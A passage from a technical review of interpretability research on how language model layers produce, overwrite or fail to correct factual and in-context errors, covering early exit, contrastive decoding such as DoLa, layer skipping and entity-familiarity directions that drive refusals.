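Early exit began as a way to save computing time, since easy tokens may not need every layer. A typical rule compares a confidence score with a threshold λ:

exit at the first layer ℓ where confidence(ℓ) ≥ λ

If no layer reaches the threshold, the model runs all its layers. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, applied this rule to every token of generated text. They tried three confidence scores: the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, the similarity between a layer's state and the previous layer's, and the output of a small classifier that predicts whether it is safe to stop. Their method, CALM, made generation up to three times as fast.

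CALM wouldn't correct the Sydney error, because it is designed mainly to reproduce the full model's output. If the full model answers Sydney, a perfect version of CALM answers Sydney too, only sooner. One test used a rule that was given the final prediction in advance and stopped at the first layer that agreed with it. An eight-layer model then needed only 1.53 layers per token on average, and its summaries were almost as good as before. But CALM trains every layer to make predictions, which ordinary training doesn't do.

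Newer results are less encouraging. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) found that when a 24-layer model had to produce every token from layer 12, its text usually stayed coherent for only about eight tokens, because each bad token became part of the context for the next. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) questions whether the intermediate layers of recent models are still suitable for early exit. The method therefore works best for studying errors on questions with short answers.

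### When the examples in the prompt are wrong

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used early exit to find out where errors come from. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets and one toy task. Each prompt gave up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, followed by a new item. In some prompts all the labels were right, and in others the researchers had swapped them consistently, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive".

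GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 falsely labeled examples than with 40 correctly labeled ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the label that matched the false pattern, so it was following the pattern and not just answering at random.

Halawi and colleagues then decoded every layer with the logit lens. They corrected for any general bias towards one label by comparing each label's probability with its median over the dataset. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. At what they call the critical layers, it diverged sharply, rising with true examples and falling with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. GPT-J's prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than its final one on all but one dataset. Llama-2-7B's prediction after layer 19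 was more accurate than its final one on all 14 datasets.

The researchers call this overthinking. To find its cause, they switched off the late attention heads, the late MLPs or both, and measured average accuracy over the 14 datasets:

| Model | Labels in the examples | Full model | Without late attention | Without late MLPs | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | false | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
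| GPT-J | true | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | false | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT2-XL | true | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | false | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | true | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.2% |

Late attention caused nearly all the damage in GPT-J, but removing late layers from GPT-NeoX made little difference when the labels were false. The effect is therefore much stronger in some models than others.

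The next step was to look for individual heads. The researchers wanted heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item, and gave each head a score:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − average attention to the labels of each other class

Halawi and colleagues used only the toy task to pick the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Switching these off closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between true and false examples on the other 14 datasets, and only slightly reduced performance when the examples were true. Switching off five random heads had little effect. On the toy task, the selected heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's, while random heads raised neither more than the other. Halawi and colleagues call the selected heads false induction heads, after induction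 heads, a known type that continues patterns by copying from earlier text.

This is clear evidence that late layers can replace a better answer with a worse one. But these heads copy a false label from the prompt, and a prompt like "The capital of Australia is" contains no label to copy. It's also debatable whether the final answer is a mistake, since calling a good review "negative" is a reasonable continuation after 40 reviews with swapped labels. The late layers did select between the candidates, but they selected the one that the examples supported.

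The results with true examples are more relevant to ordinary factual errors because nothing in those prompts is misleading. The paper reports that exiting at the critical layer still helped on most datasets with these prompts. But in the three models in the table, removing all the late layers changed average accuracy by −1.5 to +0.5 points, which is weak evidence that the late layers do harm in general.

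Later work supports the broad picture. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that when examples conflict, models encode both the correct rule and the corrupted one in the middle layers and select one in the late layers. *When Context Misleads* (2026) traced part of the effect of misleading context in Qwen3-4B to MLP neurons, mostly in the last three layers. But the search covered only the last third of the network, so it can't show that earlier layers matter less.

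Removing the heads that copy false labels may also impair useful abilities. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) points out that heads of this kind contribute to tasks such as solving ciphers and adding in base 8.

### Ignoring a misleading context

A practical system can't detect in advance whether its context is misleading. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines early exit with a fallback. The system uses an intermediate prediction if its confidence reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system discards the context and uses the model's answer to the question without it.

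They define the harm from a context as

harm = error with the context − error without it

and use a calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps the average harm below a chosen limit. The limit held in tests on nine tasks with five models, including mixtures of good and bad contexts. It applies only to averages and assumes that new questions resemble the calibration set, so a particular prompt can still mislead the model.

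One of the tasks was SQuAD 2.0, a reading test where some passages contain a plausible but wrong answer. The system fell back to answering from the question alone for 3.0% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the helpful ones. In those misleading cases, the answer without the passage was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

The fallback helps only if the model answers correctly without the context. A model that answers "Sydney" when given only the question would fall back on "Sydney".

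Wynn and colleagues also had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, because early layers often assigned high confidence to wrong answers. High confidence at an intermediate layer therefore doesn't show that the model had the right answer and later lost it.

### Choosing the best layer in hindsight

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a much larger claim about lost answers in *RAEE*, which introduces a method called retrieval-augmented early exit. They decoded every layer of RoBERTa-Large, a 24-layer model that fills in a missing word, on eight classification tasks. On average, an intermediate layer had the right prediction in 90.66% of the cases where the final prediction was wrong. They conclude that early exit could correct these errors "if we can exit properly".

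This is weaker support for a failed late choice than it seems, because six of the eight tasks had only two possible labels, such as "terrible" and "great" for a review. The other two had five and six. With two labels, if the final answer is wrong, the other label is right, so a single change in the readout anywhere in the network is enough to count as a rescue.

Suppose that ten layers each guess by flipping a coin. The chance that at least one of them is right is

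1 − (1/2)^10 = 1023/1024 ≈ 99.9%

If the 23 layers before RoBERTa's last one each guessed independently, at least one would be right almost every time on a two-way question, about 99.4% of the time with five labels and 98.5% with six. As with Yu and colleagues' 1% threshold, real layers aren't independent, so the true figure for guessing would be lower. Still, a network could reach 100% without any knowledge. If layer 5 always gave "terrible" and layer 6 always gave "great", one of the two would be right for every review.

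These calculations assume that the readout chooses only among the permitted labels. The paper doesn't state this directly, but scores near 50% on many of the two-way tasks suggest it.

To make use of a correct intermediate answer, a system has to pick the layer without knowing the answer. RAEE does this by finding the 12 most similar training examples and checking which layers classified them correctly. The results for RoBERTa-Large are mixed:

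| Task | Labels | Full model | RAEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| CR (product reviews) | 2 | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 5 | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 2 | 51.5% | 84.1% |
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 32.4% | 62.4% |

With RAEE, accuracy rose by one point on SST-2 and fell by more than eleven points on CR. If RAEE could correct 90.66% of the errors on SST-2, accuracy there would have risen to about 98%.

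The large gains on SUBJ and TREC may not come from knowledge in the intermediate layers either. If some layers nearly always give one label and others nearly always give another, choosing a layer amounts to choosing a label. RAEE chooses the layer from similar labelled examples, so it could work like a simple classifier that copies their labels. Its result for Gemma-7B makes this rather likely. Huang and colleagues report 90% accuracy on SUBJ with an average exit layer of 0.51 out of 28, and it would be surprising if the model could recognise a subjective sentence that early.

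Researchers can also find a correct answer in hindsight by choosing among readouts. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) decoded the same layers of LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B in two ways on three sets of questions. Plain decoding was right 25.2% of the time on average, and the new method 68.4%. Someone who tries many layers with several readouts will find more right answers, some of them by chance. But a single poor readout can miss an answer that the model already has.

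For open questions about facts, such as those asking for a country's capital, a random guess is much less likely to be right because there are many possible answers. But if the top-ranked capital keeps changing from layer to layer, the right one may lead briefly by chance, so this test also needs a comparison with other capitals.

### Right answers that arrive late

Late layers can also turn a wrong prediction into a right one. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) found this in 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Deng wrote 278 pairs of short texts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer, such as a negation. An invented example is "The lamp is on" and "The lamp is not on", with "bright" and "dark" as the possible answers.

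For each text and layer, Deng measured how strongly the readout preferred one answer to the other, then compared the two texts:

margin(ℓ) = logit of "bright" − logit of "dark"

D(ℓ) = margin for the first text − margin for the second

If "bright" is simply a more common word, it raises both margins and the effect cancels out. In this example, D should be positive at the end. A negative value in a middle layer means the negation is having the opposite of the effect it should have.

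The models got at least 97% of the pairs right, but D often had the wrong sign in the middle layers and was corrected only in later ones. Deng calls this the wrong-dip and measures it at its deepest point between 25% and 90% of the way through the network. This again chooses the layer in hindsight, and a curve that fluctuates randomly will usually dip below zero somewhere, so the score needs support from other evidence.

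Deng first ran a causal check by moving middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and letting the model continue from there. In the Qwen2.5 models, these states pushed the output towards the wrong word, so the wrong preference wasn't just an effect of the lens.

In Llama-3-8B, the raw logit lens showed an average dip of 0.72, but the same causal check measured only 0.023. A researcher using only the lens would have concluded that Llama also starts with the wrong answer and corrects it late, which barely happened on these questions. The tuned lens also had a problem, because its results depended on its training text. A version trained on texts like the test questions made the dip smaller, while one trained on general text restored it. Deng thinks the first version had learned to correct the error itself.

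As a second check, Deng removed what the last 15% of the layers add to the residual stream. If these layers correct some answers, those answers should fail first. On questions about who did what to whom, Qwen2.5-7B's answer changed for 29.3% of questions in the third with the deepest dips and 3.4% in the third with the shallowest. On the original questions, the figures were 11.0% and 0%, and overall accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%.

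Part of this difference is almost automatic, because if the running total still favours the wrong answer when the last 15% of the layers begin, removing everything they add will leave the wrong answer ahead. About 70% of the questions with the deepest dips kept their answers without those layers' contributions, so in most of these cases the correct answer had already regained the lead before those layers began.

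When Deng simplified the weights of late MLPs in small Qwen models, answers to questions with deep dips were three to seven times as likely to change. Storing all the weights less precisely also caused errors, but not mainly on those questions. Deep dips therefore don't just mark questions whose answers change easily under any kind of compression.

However, the late correction isn't essential, and two models can be equally accurate while one relies much more on its late layers. Deng fine-tuned models with an added penalty for favouring the wrong answer in the middle layers. In two Qwen models, the penalty cut the causal measure of the dip by 67% and 70%, and accuracy stayed at or near 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached the same accuracy but made the dip deeper.

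If Sydney leads from the middle layers onwards in a factual error, this could mean that an early association caused the error and the late layers had no part in it. It could also mean that a late correction, which normally puts Canberra ahead, did not happen, since in Deng's experiments the wrong answer sometimes leads in the middle of runs that end correctly. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to check whether Sydney also leads for a while when the model gets the capital right.

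The comparison with recall is limited because Deng's texts contain the information that decides the answer, while a model has to retrieve Australia's capital from what it learned in training. Weakening or compression also caused the failures artificially, so they don't show that natural errors arise this way.

Together with the false examples, these results rule out exiting at a middle layer as a simple repair. An early exit would help when later layers copy a false label, but it would hurt when those layers are still needed to process "not".

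### A late colour and an early sound

Researchers can more easily see where an error begins in models that take images or audio, because they know what information the model received. Two studies of these models reached opposite conclusions about when errors begin.

*Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines models that describe images. In one example, the image showed a black apple. Under the logit lens, "black" was the top prediction from around layer 17 until the last two layers, where "red" replaced it. Both words are colours, and red is a typical colour for an apple, so this looks much like a late switch from Canberra to Sydney when a model is asked for Australia's capital.

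The researchers also decoded each attention and MLP output separately. "Red" never ranked first in any of them, but it was a lower-ranked candidate in many layers, and these small contributions added up until it overtook "black". They call this pattern the accumulation of subdominant tokens and treat it as a sign of error.

But a word can have the highest total score without ranking first in any single contribution, and Chughtai and colleagues found that correct recall also depends on adding up many contributions. A late change isn't by itself a sign of error either, since Lyu and colleagues note that the top word often changes in the last two layers even when the output is correct.

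Their correction method gives broader evidence than the apple example. It replaces any word that never ranked first in an attention or MLP output with the word that most often ranked first during that step. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, as calculating the 90.66% figure for RoBERTa did. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of longer image descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 55.1% to 33.6%, and the descriptions still covered about the same share of the real objects. So the model's internal outputs often contained a safer word than the one it chose. On yes-or-no questions about objects, however, accuracy usually rose by less than one point.

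In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni a sound clip and a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with the model's own written caption in place of the sound. For one clip of a roar, the model answered "lion" from the sound and "wolf" from the caption.

Researchers found 73 clips where the model was right when given the sound but wrong when given the caption, and used the logit lens to find where the wrong idea took over in the caption runs. The median takeover point was 12% of the way through the network, and 84.9% of the wrong answers had formed before the output layer. The researchers conclude that the model usually commits to such errors early and never revises them.

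The exact depth is doubtful because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. In their main experiment, the lens couldn't distinguish a real clip from silence until about 12% of the way through the model. About half of the takeovers therefore occurred in layers where the lens did not yet show a clear effect of the sound.

A patching experiment gives firmer evidence that the answer wasn't decided in the late layers. The researchers took ten clips that the model got wrong without sound, and restored internal states from the run with sound. Restoring the states at the audio positions corrected all ten answers when done in the early layers, nine in the middle layers, and none in the last fifth of the network. By then, later positions had probably already copied the relevant information.

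The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the models had different information. The vision model had the image, and "black" was its leading answer for many layers before another answer overtook it. In the audio study, the caption left out the sound that distinguished the right answer, so the late layers could not recover "lion". We would expect a wrong answer early on when the deciding information is missing, as it would be in a language model that never retrieved Canberra.

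## Correcting facts by contrasting late and early layers

Early exit helps when the late layers replace a right answer with a wrong one. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) assumes the opposite, that late layers add factual knowledge but not always enough to change the answer. Its method, decoding by contrasting layers, favours the tokens whose probability has grown most since an earlier layer.

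They illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" is high and roughly constant across the layers, presumably because it is a plausible way to continue the sentence. The probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises in the higher layers. Even if "Seattle" is still more probable in the final layer, this rise can be used to identify "Olympia" as the answer.

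### How the contrast works

DoLa repeats three steps for every new token:

1. It decodes a set of earlier layers with the logit lens and picks the layer M whose prediction differs most from that of the last layer, N. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence.
2. It keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability.
3. It gives each remaining token x a new score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

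score(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x) = log[ q_N(x) ÷ q_M(x) ]

Here q_N and q_M are the probabilities at the two layers. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Layer M | Last layer | Growth | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.50 | × 1.11 | 0.11 | 16% |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | × 6 | 1.79 | 84% |
| rain | 0.00001 | 0.002 | × 200 | 5.30 | removed |

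The new probabilities are proportional to growth, so Olympia's is 6 ÷ 7.11, or about 0.84. Without the second step, "rain" would have the highest probability because it grew by the largest factor, even though its original late-layer probability is very small.

Chuang and colleagues based the choice of layer on a pattern in LLaMA-7B. The model's predictions of words such as "was" barely changed after the middle layers, while its predictions of names and dates kept changing almost to the end. In news text, the layer whose predictions differed most from the last layer's was layer 20 or later for 59% of the tokens in names, but for only 22% of other tokens. These results don't show that the late changes make the names more accurate.

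### Which errors a contrast can fix

Suppose that a right answer r and a wrong answer w both pass the second step. DoLa prefers r if r grew by a larger factor, which is the same as

q_N(r) ÷ q_N(w) > q_M(r) ÷ q_M(w)

The right answer's probability must therefore have risen relative to the wrong answer's between the two layers, but it can still be lower at the late layer. A rise in the category mass C doesn't help, because if every city's probability grows by the same factor, every city gets the same score.

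The Seattle example meets this condition because the wrong answer leads from early on and the late layers only partly correct it. The failed late choice in model Y, the invented example of the Sydney error, doesn't meet it, because Canberra's probability grew by a factor of 1.5 between layers 20 and 32 while Sydney's grew by a factor of 5.25. DoLa would therefore make that error worse. It would also do harm if the model had retrieved Canberra and then overwritten it, since Canberra's probability would be falling. If the model never retrieved the fact, there is no difference between layers for DoLa to amplify.

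When DoLa corrects an error, the late layers had probably shifted the model toward the right answer, but not far enough. The late layers may also have caused the errors that DoLa fails to correct.

DoLa also can't change a very confident prediction. If the top token has more than 10/11 of the probability (about 91%), no other token can reach DoLa's cutoff of a tenth of that. In their study of confident errors, Huang and colleagues tried a simpler contrast that subtracts a fifth of an earlier layer's logits. With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, it removed only 27 of 324 such errors (8.3%) while keeping 97.1% of the right answers. Simple classifiers trained on intermediate states found no trace of the right answers, so the contrast may have had little to amplify.

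### The original gains

Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt a model to repeat a common misconception. Its MC1 score is the share of questions where the best true answer gets the highest score, and MC2 is the share of probability that goes to true answers. In FACTOR, the model picks the one true continuation of a passage from four. StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K consists of maths word problems. All figures are percentages, without and with DoLa:

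| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers both true and informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
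| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The large gains are all on TruthfulQA, and some of them have little to do with better recall. The 33B model's written answers improved because it replied "I have no comment" in 8.2% of cases instead of 38.1%. TruthfulQA counts that reply as true but uninformative, and the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

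The MC2 gains also depend on leaving out the final softmax when scoring answers. Chuang and colleagues did this for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because it gave better results. LLaMA-7B scored 63.8% without the softmax and 52.2% with it. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found that the token scores are all positive without the softmax, so each extra token raises an answer's score. In several TruthfulQA questions, the true answer is the longest.

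To see how much this mattered, they added a constant to the last layer's scores without using any earlier layer. LLaMA-7B's MC2 score rose from 40.6% to 61.5%, almost the same as the 61.8% they got from DoLa without the softmax, so a preference for long answers was enough to produce nearly the whole gain.

### Other models

Da Silva and colleagues found that, with the softmax restored, DoLa still raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 score from 41% to 52% and Pythia-6.9B's from 37% to 52%. But it changed the scores of the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo models they tested by at most one point, and it lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 63% to 46%. On the news part of FACTOR, only LLaMA-7B gained more than one point. These figures are for the best settings found for each model, so they should, if anything, favour DoLa.

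Their readouts suggest a reason. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of the right and wrong tokens both stayed low until they started to rise at the same layer. If an early layer gives Seattle and Olympia about the same tiny probability, dividing the late layer's probabilities by it leaves their order unchanged. The logit lens may make this rise look later than it is, but DoLa uses the same lens and would have the same problem.

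*PruneCD* (2025) also found that early predictions gave no meaningful guidance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and that DoLa often chose the earliest layer it was allowed to use. It instead makes the weaker prediction by skipping eight middle layers but still running the later ones, which keeps that prediction usable. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) argues against using one contrast layer for all tokens and tracks how each token's probability grows across the layers.

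DoLa's gains aren't limited to the first LLaMA models, however. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa raised Gemma-7B's MC1 score from 31.5% to 36.8%, although contrastive methods lowered Gemma-2-2B's results on FACTOR. Small models may have too little to contrast. When Chuang and colleagues tried DoLa on GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on FACTOR's news questions fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

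### A retest on questions the model got wrong

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many right answers a method makes wrong. When Yu and colleagues tested their fine-tuning method, they also recorded how many errors DoLa fixed on the paraphrased questions and how many right answers it kept. A simple alternative was to put five solved examples in the prompt.

| Model and method | Natural Questions, fixed | Natural Questions, kept | TruthfulQA, fixed | TruthfulQA, kept |
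|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, DoLa | 27.0% | 69.6% | 43.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, five examples | 27.5% | 91.7% | 36.8% | 97.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B, DoLa | 23.8% | 66.5% | 46.6% | 88.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B, five examples | 22.6% | 98.5% | 28.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-J, DoLa | 16.8% | 71.7% | 37.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-J, five examples | 13.8% | 74.9% | 30.6% | 96.1% |

On Natural Questions, DoLa fixed about as many of Llama-2's errors as the five examples did, but lost 30% of the right answers instead of 8%. If these rates held for a whole test, DoLa would raise accuracy only for a model that started below

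27.0 ÷ (27.0 + 30.4) ≈ 47%

The limit would be about 77% with the five examples. Even the 27% may overstate the effect of both methods, since a new wording alone can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the comparison has no results for the paraphrases with ordinary decoding.

These losses are expected given the condition for a contrast to work. If the right answer has led since the middle layers, its score may grow little in the later ones, so DoLa can prefer a plausible competitor whose score started lower and grew faster.

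On TruthfulQA, where the model chooses between given answers, DoLa fixed more errors than the five examples did. Yu and colleagues averaged over the tokens in each answer, which should limit the advantage of long answers. They think DoLa helps little on Natural Questions because the models often lack the knowledge. That is plausible, but they did not split these results by the cause of the error. The formats also differ, since a model has to produce its own answer on Natural Questions, while TruthfulQA includes the right one among the options.

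### Skipping layers that reverse direction

Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, blame some of the late layers that DoLa relies on. When they removed layers from LLaMA3-8B one at a time, starting in the middle, accuracy sometimes went up. The harmful layers tended to be those that reversed the change made by the layer before. Their method, DeLask, looks for such reversals while the model is running:

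change at layer j: Δ(j) = p(j) − p(j−1)

reversal at layer j: c(j) = cosine similarity of Δ(j) and Δ(j−1)

where p(j) is the list of token probabilities that the logit lens gives at layer j. If one layer moves probability from Canberra to Sydney and the next moves it back, c is close to −1. But c has the same value if the first layer moves probability towards Canberra and the second undoes it. A reversal can therefore be a correction, like the late ones that Deng found in sentences with a negation.

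When c falls below −0.15, DeLask mixes the layer's output with the previous layer's:

new h(j) = α · h(j) + (1 − α) · h(j−1)

The weight α is supposed to shrink as the reversal gets stronger, but Li and colleagues calculate it as the sigmoid of 0.01 × c, which stays between 0.497 and 0.5 for every possible reversal. In practice, DeLask therefore halves whatever a flagged layer adds.

| LLaMA3-8B | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | DeLask |
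|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 39.7% | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 57.1% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| MMLU | 65.3% | 61.4% | 65.4% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 70.8% | 72.7% |

DoLa again did worse than ordinary decoding on a newer model. DeLask's gains are small, and the TruthfulQA figures come from the best of several settings tried on that same benchmark. Changing the factor from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly alters α, but it lowered the MC2 score from 58.8% to 56.6%, which is below ordinary decoding. The improvement on TruthfulQA could therefore be mostly noise.

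### No single direction towards the truth

Ranade (2026) argues in *TRACE* that no fixed rule for contrasting or skipping late layers can work for every question if those layers sometimes add the right answer and sometimes remove it. Ranade cites an earlier test in which DoLa lowered Mistral-7B's share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 53.8% to 42.9%.

TRACE scores every candidate answer at every layer with the logit lens and then chooses between three corrections:

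- If the layers rank the candidates in ways that differ by more than strength or sign, TRACE can use the layer with the clearest winner. It does this only if the last layer is uncertain enough.
- If the layers differ only in strength or sign, it can replace the final scores with a summary of several layers, or move them away from that summary, much as DoLa moves away from an early layer.
- In some models, it replaces the second correction with a return to the readout before the first layer, when the final prediction has low confidence. A ratio calculated from the model's weights decides which models these are.

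Ranade tested 15 models on TruthfulQA and two parts of HaluEval, another collection of true and false answers. TRACE used the same settings throughout and improved results for all 45 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 12.3 points on MC1. On one TruthfulQA question, Qwen3-14B favoured the true answer in layers 0 to 39 and switched to "21 years old" only at the end, which looks like overwriting.

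Another example is less convincing. The question is whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila, and the answer labelled as true is "yes". A gin and tonic contains no tequila, so the late switch to a negative answer was probably a correction.

The largest gain was on HaluEval's summaries, where Gemma-3-1B rose from 30.2% to 77.4%. If each item had one true and one false candidate, as in the original HaluEval data, reversing every choice would have raised the score to 69.8%. A starting score so far below chance suggests that the model's errors came from a systematic skew in its ranking, perhaps caused by the style of the summaries, rather than from a failure to select facts it knew.

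Six of the models, including Llama-3.3-70B, used the readout before the first layer as their fallback. At that point, no attention head has copied anything from the question, so the readout can't contain a recalled fact about the subject. If it favours true answers, it must be because of their wording.

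## Answering about a name the model does not know

Early exit and contrastive decoding can only help if the model contains the right answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, and it answered "Berlin, Germany". A city is the right kind of answer, but the base version had failed every test question about Barnhorst, so the late layers probably had no correct city to choose. If so, the model's mistake was to answer instead of saying that it didn't know.

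### Directions for known and unknown names

To test whether a model registers that a name is unfamiliar, Ferrando and colleagues collected about 35,000 players, films, cities and songs and had Gemma 2 complete facts about them, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Because only a few directions are active at a time, researchers can often work out what each one responds to.

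At the last token of each name, they gave every direction a score:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

For known names they reversed the subtraction. Each time, they picked the direction with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name, so it had to work for all of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name direction responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name direction to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best directions appeared around the middle of the network.

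As a check, the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name direction was active for 53% to 76% of the titles, depending on the model, and the known-name direction for 6% to 22%. The signal is therefore far from perfect, although some of the titles may have appeared in the training data.

### Causing refusals and invented facts

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added one of them to the residual stream, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt:

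new state = state + α · direction

This is called steering, and α sets its strength. Steering with the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, when it had refused only some before. It also made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Removing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

Steering with the known-name direction had a smaller effect. It lowered the refusal rate slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, the model refused to give the birth date of Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but after steering it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

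The researchers found these directions in the base model, before the fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to refuse. They suggest that fine-tuning reused an existing signal.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found a stronger effect in both directions with a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, and Polish names. Steering along a single familiarity direction raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered it for unknown names from 73% to 0%. Without steering, the few well-known athletes the model refused to describe mostly had low familiarity scores. But the prompts only asked who or what each name was, so we can't tell from them whether the invented answers would fit a particular relation.

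### Less attention to an unknown name

The directions also affect recall. Ferrando and colleagues identified two attention heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, that move facts about a name to the last position. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the heads promoted words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". Both heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-name direction increased it.

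When the model attends less to the name, the subject contributes less. This could also matter for facts the model has learned, if the unknown-name direction became active for a familiar name by mistake.

### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the same kind of mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced how these influenced each other, and tested the result by changing some of the features in the original model.

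When Haiku was continuing a text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Training on text encourages this, since a plausible guess is better than none. When the researchers asked for Batkin's sport in a conversation, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

In the conversation, sports features still promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the refusal appears to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal.

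When the question was about Michael Jordan, a familiar name, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered "Basketball" instead of refusing. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

A model can make an error when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-author. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

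For Karpathy, several of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku answered because it recognised the name, even though it did not know any paper by Karpathy. They do not report testing whether it knew one by asking about his papers in other ways, so Haiku may have learned one and failed to retrieve it.

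They also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer a question about Michael Jordan. They think they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

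### Why the guess belongs to the right category

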